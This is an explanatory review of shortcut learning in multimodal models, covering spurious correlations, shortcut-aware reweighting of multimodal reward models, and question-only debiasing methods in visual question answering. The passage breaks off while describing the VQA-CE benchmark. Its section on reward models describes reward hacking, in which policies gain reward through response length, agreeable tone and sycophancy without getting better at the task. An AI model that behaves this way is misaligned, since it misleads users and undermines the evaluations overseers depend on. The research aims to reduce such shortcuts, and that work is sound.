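# Does Mitigating Text-Only Shortcuts in Multimodal Models Generalise to Visual and Cross-Modal Cues?

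## What counts as a shortcut in multimodal training data?

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, such as a written question with a photograph or a sound recording. Like most machine-learning models, it learns from examples labelled with the answer it should give, and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit those labels. Any feature of the input that correlates with the label helps the model fit it, including features that have nothing to do with the task.

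A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a prediction rule that a model bases on such a link. Spurious correlations are properties of the data, so a dataset can contain plenty that a particular model never picks up. Researchers have often used the two terms interchangeably, along with "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face). The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives them separate formal definitions.

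### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard illustration of a shortcut is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most cow pictures come from green pastures and most camel pictures from deserts, so the network can do very well in training by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

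An environment is a source or setting of data in which the spurious correlation has one fixed strength. In the thought experiment, cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one environment and in 90% of those from another, taken in a different country. This variation helps distinguish the cow from the shortcut, because cows look the same in both countries while the link between cows and grass changes. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling all the data together discards this information.

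A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. The counts below are invented. They assume 1,000 images, half of which show cows, and that 90% of the images of each animal show it on its usual background.

| Group | Images | Answer from "green means cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | Cow (right) |
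| Cow on sand | 50 | Camel (wrong) |
| Camel on sand | 450 | Camel (right) |
| Camel on grass | 50 | Cow (wrong) |

The background rule gets 900 of the 1,000 images right, for an average accuracy of 90%. It gets every image in the two small groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. The 100 images in those groups are conflict examples, in which the shortcut and the intended evidence (here the animal) point to different answers. Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which record each example's group, so someone has to note the background of every image. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the same four groups into a synthetic dataset whose group sizes differ between environments. In this dataset, the background feature is a hundred times as large as the animal feature, which makes the animal hard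 to learn with the usual stepwise training methods.

Trained networks do behave this way, though less starkly than the invented rule. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds to make a dataset called Waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of training images correctly even in their worst group, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

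Average test accuracy also did little to reveal the problem, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. Such a test is in-distribution (many papers write i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). An out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., test uses data from a different source. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that pass the in-distribution test but fail the o.o.d. one. They trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and no in-distribution test could have shown which rule it used. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to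 chance when location no longer predicted the answer.

Papers disagree about whether a spurious correlation can be perfect. The definition in Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, requires the spurious feature to occur with more than one label, so that counterexamples exist. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a perfect correlation can be spurious too. This matters in practice for reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence on the loss than others. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the groups for cows on sand and camels on grass are empty, so reweighting has no conflict examples to work with.

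### Four kinds of cue

A model with several inputs can find shortcuts in more places. It helps to sort these cues by what a model needs in order to use them.

A text-only shortcut uses only the words of the question or the response. The simplest example is response length. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined three datasets in which each example has an image, a question and two responses, one marked as better. The better response was the longer one in 67.8% of training pairs in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID. The correlation between length and preference is therefore positive in the first two datasets and negative in POVID, where always choosing the longer response would do worse than chance.

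A visual shortcut uses only image content, such as the grass behind a cow or an object that often appears with the label. It can make a model miss an object or report one that isn't there. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found in *SpurLens* that models trained on both language and images also use visual shortcuts. The models recognised objects less accurately when the researchers removed the spurious cues, and the cues made them report absent objects more than ten times as often.

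A multimodal shortcut needs a combination of cues. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched a large training set for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures, to find simple predictive rules. They found that when a question contains the words "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" in 98.05% of 667 cases. Neither cue is enough alone, because the words could refer to any sport and a picture of a racket could come with many different questions. Even the combination fails when the question is about something else in the image, such as which sport the field in the background is for, when the answer is soccer.

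Rackets are good evidence of tennis, but Dancette and colleagues still call this rule a shortcut because it ignores word order and the position of things in the image. The answer to the soccer question depends on both.

Cross-modal shortcuts answer a question about one modality from another. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied omni-modal models, which take text, images and sound, and give the case of a model that receives a picture of a cello and the sound of a trumpet. Asked about the sound, it describes a cello. Their definition of correct behaviour is that the probability of each answer should stay the same when one replaces the image and keeps the question and the sound:

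$$p(A \mid Q, \text{sound}, \text{image}) = p(A \mid Q, \text{sound}, \text{image}') \quad \text{for every other image}'$$

Accuracy on ordinary recordings cannot show whether a model meets this condition. The instrument on screen is nearly always the one playing, so a model that answers from the picture alone will almost always be right.

The failure becomes visible only when the inputs disagree. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) swaps the soundtracks of videos and has models describe the visuals and the audio. Another language model scored the match between Qwen2.5-Omni's description of the sound and the real sound at 60% on intact videos and 23% on swapped ones. The swapped videos are artificial, but sound and picture can also differ in ordinary videos, such as when an ambulance siren comes from a street the camera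 does not show.

### "Spurious" does not mean "from one modality"

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task, so shortcuts can't be identified by modality alone. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of waterbirds photographed against water. The water is a spurious feature if the task is to classify the animal, but if the task is to classify the habitat, the water is the evidence and the bird's plumage is the distraction. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being found on water more often, from those that come from sampling, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. More careful collection can remove the signature, but it can't do much about real correlations, such as the usual one between how a cello looks and how it sounds.

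The shortcut can be in the image while the text is the legitimate evidence. In multimodal sentiment analysis, a model judges from a speaker's words, face and voice whether an opinion is favourable. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) identifies black clothing and a white background as shortcut cues in one such dataset, and describes a case in which unreliable cues from the other modalities override informative text. The text in this dataset contains spurious cues too, because some neutral words happened to occur more often with one label.

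A model that does well without the image has not necessarily taken a shortcut. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 omni-modal models on four-option questions with all images and sound removed. On average, the models scored about 16 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. The paper calls this surplus a text-only shortcut gap, and some of it probably does come from shortcuts. But the models still had the full text, and where the text contains the answer, they should use it. When the models had only the answer options, accuracy was 29.96%, about 5 points above guessing, so the wording of the options could account for roughly a third of the surplus.

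Li and colleagues use the term "unimodal spurious correlations" and state that "unimodal" means text-only. The term can mislead because a background shortcut is also unimodal in the ordinary sense, but their experiments do not cover it.

### Shortcuts in a reward model

The paper's experiments concern multimodal reward models. A reward model gives a response a number, the reward, and stands in for human judgement where asking people every time would be too slow. A multimodal reward model gives the reward $r(v,q,a)$ to a response $a$ to an image $v$ and a query $q$. Developers train it on preference pairs because they have no correct scores to use. Each pair consists of two responses to the same image and query, one of which a person or another model preferred.

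The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns scores into preferences. With $a^+$ for the preferred response and $a^-$ for the rejected one, it sets

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid v,q) = \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^+) - r(v,q,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^+) - r(v,q,a^-)\big)\big]$$

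The loss for each pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The formula includes the image but doesn't require the model to use it. If length or phrasing separates the responses in most pairs, the model can greatly reduce the loss without using the image.

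The terms from the cows and camels example also apply to preference data. The label is which response won, the spurious feature is which response is longer, and the conflict examples are pairs in which the longer response lost. In RLHF-V, the better response was not the longer one in about a third of the pairs, so that dataset at least contains many counterexamples to a length rule.

A shortcut does more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier because other systems optimise for the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, a policy model (the model that writes the responses) trains to maximise the reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Best-of-N selection involves no further training and keeps the highest-scoring of N responses from the policy (N was 64 in the tests by Li and colleagues). Both methods favour high scores, even when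 a shortcut produced them. A classifier that wrongly favours long responses makes mistakes only on the examples it is given, while a policy trained on the same preference learns to write long responses, and so produces more and more cases in which length is a poor guide to quality.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without getting better at the task. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, trace it in text-only systems to shortcuts such as length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, which is telling users what they already believe. Images make reward hacking harder to catch. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the main evidence in a multimodal task is visual, which a reward that depends mostly on text cannot check well.

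Li and colleagues propose training a second, text-only reward model alongside the main one and giving more weight to the pairs on which the text-only model does badly. The text-only model is a proxy, an auxiliary model restricted to the suspected cue, and its errors show where the shortcut fails. They tested this on text-only shortcuts. In an appendix, they call the design "modality-agnostic" because an image-only or background-only proxy could be swapped in for another kind of cue, with the reweighting unchanged.

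They report no experiment testing that claim. It seems reasonable for a background, which can be shown to a model alone. It is less obvious what the proxy should be for "what sport" and a racket, where the cue is the combination of the two. The cello is also harder, because a proxy that sees only the picture would be right about almost every ordinary recording. Experiments are needed to show whether a method built for text-only shortcuts also works on visual, multimodal and cross-modal ones.

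## How does shortcut-aware reweighting counter text-only shortcuts, and how well does it work?

Li and colleagues built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters that takes images and text. They replaced the layer that produces words with one that produces a single score, kept the image encoder fixed, and trained everything else for one pass over a preference dataset. They did this separately for three datasets whose makers built their preference pairs in quite different ways.

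VLFeedback is the largest dataset, with 79,258 training instructions and four responses to each. Its preferences come from another model, GPT-4V. POVID has 16,336 instructions, and its rejected responses are standard answers with hallucinations (false claims about the image) added. RLHF-V has 5,265 instructions, and its preferences come from people who corrected a model's mistakes.

The preferred responses in all three datasets are faithful and helpful answers to questions about images, so a reward model that learned to recognise such answers in one dataset should also recognise them in the others. The table shows how often each model gave the preferred response the higher score, where guessing would get 50%.

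| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averages 91.4% across the three in-distribution results and 68.1% across the six out-of-distribution results. The POVID model is the extreme case, getting every pair right on its own test set but scoring slightly below chance on RLHF-V.

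The amount of training data explains little of this. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 instructions, the model trained on them averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the full set. The POVID model was trained on five times as many instructions as this reduced set and averaged 53.9%.

### Accuracy without the image

Li and colleagues then trained reward models on the same pairs with the images removed, and tested them without images too. In-distribution accuracy was 85.4% on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V, an average drop of only 1.2 points. Models trained with images also did well without them, losing 2.8 points on average when the images were removed at test time.

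Comparisons like this can mislead when guessing already gets a good score. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for it by subtracting the accuracy of guessing, $c$, from both figures:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{a_{\text{without image}} - c}{a_{\text{with image}} - c}$$

The correction can make a large difference. Without images, a small model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, both visual benchmarks, but only 27% and 66% after the correction. For the reward models that Li and colleagues trained with images, $c$ is 50%, and the corrected figures are 88% on VLFeedback, 98% on POVID and 93% on RLHF-V. So even after the correction, these models could get nearly all of their in-distribution accuracy from the text.

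The text-only models, like the standard ones, did much worse on the datasets they hadn't trained on. This drop is the stronger sign of shortcuts, since text can be legitimate evidence.

Response length explains only a small part of the text-only models' accuracy. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the longer response was the better one half the time, accuracy fell only slightly. They found a subtler cue in POVID, where the injected hallucinations often add descriptive details unrelated to the question. A model can learn that such details mark the worse response. When they slightly edited both responses in one example, the standard model and the text-only model both preferred the wrong one. This is a single constructed case, but it is consistent with the POVID-trained model's perfect score on POVID and its failure on other datasets.

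### Measuring how much the text misleads

To measure the effect of these shortcuts, Li and colleagues defined Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They train a text-only model on the same data as the standard model, then split an out-of-distribution test set into the pairs the text-only model gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. SFD is the standard model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. For example, if the standard model gets 85% of the first group right and 45% of the second, its SFD is 40 points.

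The actual average was 39.5 points, and the six values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5. The standard models had images in all of these tests but still tended to fail where the text-only models failed.

Some pairs have wrong or debatable labels, which can also cause such a gap because any two models will tend to "fail" on those pairs together. A model without shortcuts could therefore have an SFD above zero, so a change in SFD between two training methods is easier to interpret than its absolute level.

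Li and colleagues also gave the models more visual detail by dividing each image into more pieces. This generally improved out-of-distribution accuracy, except in the models trained on VLFeedback, which already generalised fairly well. But going from 6 pieces to 12 barely changed SFD. They concluded that better access to the image would not be enough and that the training itself had to change.

### The algorithm, step by step

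The reweighting works as follows:

1. Start with two identical copies of the reward model. The main branch receives the image, the query and the responses. The text-only branch receives the same input without the image.
2. For each training pair, compute the Bradley-Terry loss of both branches. Call the main branch's loss $L$ and the text-only branch's loss $L_t$.
3. Compute the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient:

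$$\mathrm{SFC} = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

4. Multiply the main branch's loss on that pair by SFC and update the main branch. Train the text-only branch on its own loss, without any weighting.
5. After training, throw the text-only branch away.

The finished model runs exactly like a standard reward model and takes no more compute to use. Training takes more compute because it updates two models instead of one.

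SFC lies between 0 and 1. It starts at about 0.5 for every pair because neither branch has learned anything yet. The branches then diverge as the text-only one learns whatever it can predict from the words. Each pair appears only once in training, so a low $L_t$ mostly reflects patterns learned from earlier pairs, not memory of that pair.

Here are three invented pairs. The probabilities are those that each branch assigns to the labelled preference, which follow from the losses.

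| Pair | $L_t$ (probability) | $L$ (probability) | SFC | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image is needed | 2.0 (14%) | 0.5 (61%) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The text is enough | 0.02 (98%) | 0.10 (90%) | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| The label is wrong | 2.0 (14%) | 2.0 (14%) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The pair that needs the image keeps most of its weight because the text-only branch is confidently wrong and the main branch does better. The pair whose text is enough loses five-sixths of its weight, although the main branch still performs worse on it than the text-only branch does. The mislabelled pair gets the middle value because both branches do equally badly on it.

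The mislabelled pair still has the most influence on training, despite its middle SFC value. Training changes a model in proportion to the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the scores change. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of this gradient is one minus the probability in the table. Multiplying it by SFC gives 0.31 for the pair that needs the image, 0.02 for the pair where the text is enough, and 0.43 for the mislabelled pair. In standard training, the figures are 0.39, 0.10 and 0.86. Reweighting therefore raises the influence of the pair that needs the image, relative to the mislabelled pair, from less than half to nearly three-quarters.

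SFC also depends only on the ratio of the two losses. An easy pair with a loss of 0.02 in both branches therefore gets an SFC of 0.5, the same as the mislabelled pair. This does little harm because an easy pair has a tiny gradient.

One technical detail is that Li and colleagues "detach" SFC, which means that the software treats it as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the main branch's training would also take account of its own effect on the coefficient. Differentiating the weighted loss shows what would change:

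$$\frac{\partial}{\partial L}\left(\frac{L_t\,L}{L+L_t}\right) = \left(\frac{L_t}{L+L_t}\right)^2 = \mathrm{SFC}^2$$

Without detaching, the effective weight would be the square of SFC. The weight would drop from 0.8 to 0.64 for the pair that needs the image, and from 0.17 to 0.03 for the pair where the text is enough. Detaching keeps the weighting gentler and the coefficient easy to interpret.

The method needs pairs on which the text-only branch does badly, and the datasets differ greatly in how many they have. The text-only models got about 15% of the test pairs wrong on VLFeedback and RLHF-V, but only 0.5% (2 of 400) on POVID. If the training pairs are similar, POVID contains very few counterexamples to its text shortcuts, and most of the useful signal would have to come from early in training or from small differences between low losses.

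### How far the theory supports the coefficient

Li and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for SFC in an appendix. One uses information theory. The entropy $H(Y \mid T)$ is the average uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains when one knows the text $T$, and $H(Y \mid T, V)$ is what remains when one also knows the image $V$. The difference between the two is the information that the image adds, $I(V;Y \mid T)$. Li and colleagues express it as a share of the uncertainty that the text leaves:

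$$\rho = \frac{I(V;Y \mid T)}{H(Y \mid T)}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, the image adds nothing. If it is 1, the image settles the question. Since $H(Y \mid T,V) = (1-\rho)\,H(Y \mid T)$, putting the entropies in place of the two losses gives

$$\mathrm{SFC} \approx \frac{H(Y \mid T)}{H(Y \mid T) + (1-\rho)\,H(Y \mid T)} = \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

SFC then rises with $\rho$, so pairs that depend more on the image get more weight.

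The algebra is correct for averages, but the algorithm computes SFC for each pair. The share $\rho$ can't be negative, because knowing the image as well as the text can't increase uncertainty on average. The formula therefore only allows SFC values from 0.5 to 1. The pair in the table where the text was enough has an SFC of 0.17, which would need a $\rho$ of −4. Such values occur because one model can do worse on a pair with the image than another model does without it. The mislabelled pair corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0, which would mean the image is useless, although the image may clearly show that the label is wrong.

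Losses also differ from entropies. A model's average loss equals the entropy only when its probabilities are exactly right, and on new data it is otherwise higher. The algorithm measures the losses while both branches are still learning. The derivation explains why SFC is sensible to try, but it doesn't show that the weights are correct for any given pair.

The other argument links the method to group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, the approach that Sagawa and colleagues used against shortcuts such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

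$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y) \mid g\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $g$ is a group and $\ell_\theta$ is the loss. The formula requires group labels. Li and colleagues have none, so they propose treating each training pair as its own group and assume that the pairs that text predicts badly are those that matter in the worst case. Dividing each SFC by the average SFC gives weights that describe a new training distribution. If the three invented pairs were the whole dataset, each would start with a third of the weight. Reweighting would give 55% to the pair that needs the image, 34% to the mislabelled pair and 11% to the pair where the text is enough.

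SFC only loosely resembles group DRO. If every pair were its own group, group DRO would put all the weight on the pair with the highest main-branch loss, which here is the mislabelled one. SFC instead lowers a pair's weight as that loss rises, because a higher $L$ makes the fraction smaller. This probably helps when labels are noisy, but it means that group DRO's guarantee about the worst group's loss doesn't carry over. Li and colleagues claim only that their weights correlate positively with the ideal ones, and they cite the fall in SFD as evidence.

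### What improved

The experimental evidence for reweighting is stronger than the theoretical argument. Reweighting raised average o.o.d. accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5%, eliminating about a third of the o.o.d. errors, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gap between the two accuracies halved, and SFD fell in all six o.o.d. tests. A small in-distribution loss is expected if the model stops using some cues that worked on that data.

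Smaller models also improved, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points at 4 billion, compared with 10.4 at 8 billion. Scale alone didn't solve the problem, since standard models of all three sizes did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

The choice of dataset matters about as much as the algorithm, though. A standard model trained on VLFeedback averaged 79.3% on the other two datasets, slightly more than the shortcut-aware average over all three training sets. The two averages cover different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, switching from POVID to VLFeedback, even in its 3,000-instruction version, could bring a large improvement, so reweighting is most valuable when better data isn't available.

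Li and colleagues also checked whether the reward models were more useful in practice by running Best-of-64 selection on three benchmarks, with InternVL2-8B as the policy. MM-Vet tests a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness and reasoning, and MMHal-V tests whether responses stay faithful to the image. GPT-4o graded the chosen responses.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
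|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary response) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The shortcut-aware reward model did better than the standard one in all nine comparisons. The most striking results are those where the standard model did harm. On MM-Vet, the policy's first response scored 43.4. Selecting from 64 responses with the standard RLHF-V model lowered the score to 39.9, while selecting with the shortcut-aware version raised it to 44.5. Some of the other differences are small, such as 3.70 against 3.74 on MMHal-V, and without error bars it's hard to know whether they would replicate.

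Li and colleagues also varied the number of candidate responses from 1 to 64 for the models trained on VLFeedback. The standard model showed signs of overoptimisation, where choosing from more responses stops improving quality because the highest-scoring ones are increasingly those the reward model overrates. The shortcut-aware model made better use of the additional responses.

These scores rely on GPT-4o to judge responses about images, and there is some reason to doubt its judgement. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's choices between pairs of responses with people's choices. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%.

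Zou and colleagues traced this to a preference for the more informative response, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context. They divided the first benchmark's pairs by whether people had preferred the more or the less informative response, much as SFD divides pairs by whether a text-only model succeeds. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower on the pairs where people had preferred the less informative response. Equalising response lengths reduced the gap to 44.6 points, so length was again only part of the cause. The same judges often answered the original question correctly when asked it directly, which suggests that they could identify the relevant facts but did not use them when judging.

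Choosing between two responses differs from grading one, so the bias may be weaker in the Best-of-64 scores. But if a shortcut-aware reward model selected more informative responses, GPT-4o's grades might somewhat overstate its performance. Human grading of a sample would help settle this. The o.o.d. accuracy figures on RLHF-V avoid this problem because people supplied the corrections, but VLFeedback's labels come from a model related to GPT-4o.

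### The missing comparisons

The experiments compare the reweighting only with standard training, so they show that it helps but not whether this particular coefficient is needed. Dropping the pairs that a text-only model gets right, balancing the data by length, or reweighting pairs by the main model's own errors might achieve much of the same gain with less computation. The experiments also used only a text-only proxy, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing where text fails and how much from emphasising hard pairs in general. The code that Li and colleagues released would make such tests fairly easy, but no independent replication seems to have appeared as of October 2026.

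Dropping pairs has a precedent outside reward modelling. *Text Takes Over* (2025), a study of detecting a speaker's intention from words, voice and video, uses three text-only models to find and remove the examples that text alone can solve. These made up about 70% of one dataset and 50% of its successor, and all the models did worse on the remaining examples. Such filtering is a blunter form of reweighting, in which each pair gets full weight or none, and it would have removed almost all of POVID.

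Two methods for reward models work without a text-only branch. The one by Ye and colleagues benefits from knowing in advance which shortcuts to look for, and they leave multimodal data to future work. A text-only branch can pick up cues that nobody has named, like the irrelevant details in POVID. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) alter the responses without changing their meaning and measure how much the reward model's preference shifts. Pairs with a large shift get less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss. This measures what the main model currently relies on, whereas SFC depends on what a separate model has learned from text. Comparing DynaCF and SFC directly on multimodal preferences would be informative, because the text-only branch might exploit a cue that the main model has already stopped using.

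### Changing the pairs instead of their weights

Li and colleagues argue that removing shortcuts during annotation is impractical because large datasets contain many that people can't see. Some later work has still tried to remove them by controlling how the response pairs are made. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) take a caption from the web and edit it to make the rejected response. They usually change a single fact, for example turning "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The author and style stay the same, and the length usually does too, so the text alone gives much less information about which response was rejected.

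Their results show that a model quickly learns to use any remaining difference between the preferred and rejected responses. When the rejected response was the caption of another image, the model reached 99% training accuracy but did worse on a reward benchmark than before training. When it was trained to prefer human captions over model-written captions of the same images, it scored 36% on that benchmark, which is below chance. Training on pairs made by small edits raised its score 3 to 4 points more than training on the same number of pairs from an existing curated dataset.

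POVID also creates its rejected responses by altering good ones, which works only if the alterations are very tightly controlled. Even the one-fact edits weren't perfect, because some of the other edits mixed in with them shortened the rejected caption by about 5%, and the trained models still depended on length. Swapping colours and numbers also teaches a reward model little about whether a response is helpful, which is a large part of what people want it to judge.

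*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) also suggests that the choice of training data matters. Doubling a training set of 470,000 pairs by adding uncurated ones lowered overall accuracy on three reward benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%. Adding a similar number of curated pairs instead raised it to 80.5%. Li and colleagues reported no results on these benchmarks, so it is unclear how their method compares with newer reward models.

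A good benchmark score wouldn't settle the question either. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that its models' rankings on reward benchmarks did not predict their rankings in Best-of-N selection. One retrained model reduced hallucination in captions even though its scores fell on every reward benchmark. The Best-of-64 results are therefore an important complement to the accuracy figures, despite doubts about the judge.

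However, much of what makes a response good, such as clear reasoning or a direct answer, is visible in the text alone. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding text-only preference data improves multimodal reward models. SFC reduces the weight of a pair whenever the text-only branch does well on it relative to the main branch, and it can't distinguish legitimate evidence in the text from a shortcut. The rise in out-of-distribution accuracy suggests that the benefit outweighed any loss of legitimate evidence on these three datasets. On a dataset whose text cues were mostly legitimate, the same weighting could discard useful training signal.

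Best-of-64 is also a milder test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, because it only selects among responses the policy already produces. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* studied reinforcement learning on questions about safety in images and found that larger models and rewards that take the correct answer into account reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Keyword-based rewards for mentioning the right visual evidence created new shortcuts. Li and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward model, so it's unknown whether a policy trained that way would learn to exploit text cues that the reweighting missed.

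## Do methods built against text shortcuts help against visual and multimodal ones?

The most direct evidence comes from visual question answering. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers built many methods to keep models from guessing answers using the question alone, and two teams later tested several of them on shortcuts that involve the image. Some of these methods closely resemble Li and colleagues' reweighting because they also train a text-only model and use its predictions to change what the main model learns.

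### A test set with different common answers

Most of the methods target the benchmark VQA-CP v2, where "CP" stands for "changing priors". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built it from VQA v2, the standard dataset of questions about photographs. They grouped the questions by their first few words and their correct answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group only if they have the same answer, such as "white". They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set.

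The most common answers to each type of question therefore differ between training and testing. For questions that start with "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The kinds of images stay the same, and 99% of the content words in the test questions also appear in training, so a model that uses the image should still be able to answer them.

Models of the time did much worse on VQA-CP v2 than on VQA v2. The best one that Agrawal and colleagues tested fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and a model given only the question fell from 43.0% to 16.0%.

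### How LMH and RUBi use a question-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, introduced the method now known as LMH (for "learned-mixin", plus an entropy term $H$). They first train a proxy, which they call a bias-only model. For VQA-CP v2, it sees only which of 65 question types a question belongs to. They then train the main model as half of a pair, with the combined prediction

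$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big)$$

Here $p$ is the main model's probability distribution over the possible answers, $b$ is the bias-only model's, and $g(x)$ is a learned positive number that sets how much weight $b$ gets on example $x$. Training minimises the loss of the combined prediction, and only the main model is used at test time.

Suppose 90% of the training questions starting with "Is there a" have the answer "yes", and the main model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. With $g(x)=1$, the combined prediction is 90% "yes". If the answer is "yes", the loss is only 0.11, so the main model learns little from that example. If the answer is "no", the loss is 2.30. Without the bias-only model, the loss would be 0.69 in both cases.

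This scheme can fail if the model sets $g(x)$ close to zero and learns the shortcut itself. The entropy term discourages this by penalising a bias-only contribution spread evenly over the answers. On VQA-CP v2, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% with the learned mixture and to 52.1% with the entropy term added.

Clark and colleagues also tried plain reweighting, in which each example's weight is one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct answer. Of these methods, it is the most similar to the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient (SFC), and it reached only 40.1%. They showed one way it can fail in a synthetic test, where they added a token to each example that usually ruled out one of three labels. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% in nearly every case, so the weights were almost equal and had little effect. SFC also uses the main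 model's loss, so it may not fail in the same way.

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) trains a question-only branch, which receives the whole question, alongside the main model. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and training multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers before computing the loss. In the paper's example, the question is what colour a banana is. If the banana is yellow, which is the answer the branch favours, the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, but if it is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

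RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1%. The improvement came from yes/no questions (42.9% to 68.7%) and number questions (12.8% to 20.3%). On all other questions, accuracy was 43.2% with or without RUBi.

### Counterexamples to a million rules

VQA-CP v2 can't show whether such methods help with the racket rule from the first section, because it changes only the link between question types and answers. Dancette and colleagues built VQA-CE ("CE" for "counterexamples") to test for shortcuts that use words, objects or both.

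Dancette and colleagues described each training example by the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. A search algorithm then looked for combinations of these that occurred at least about eight times. Each combination that contained an answer became a rule. They kept the rules that were right at least 30% of the time in training and dropped longer rules that were less accurate than a shorter version with the same answer.

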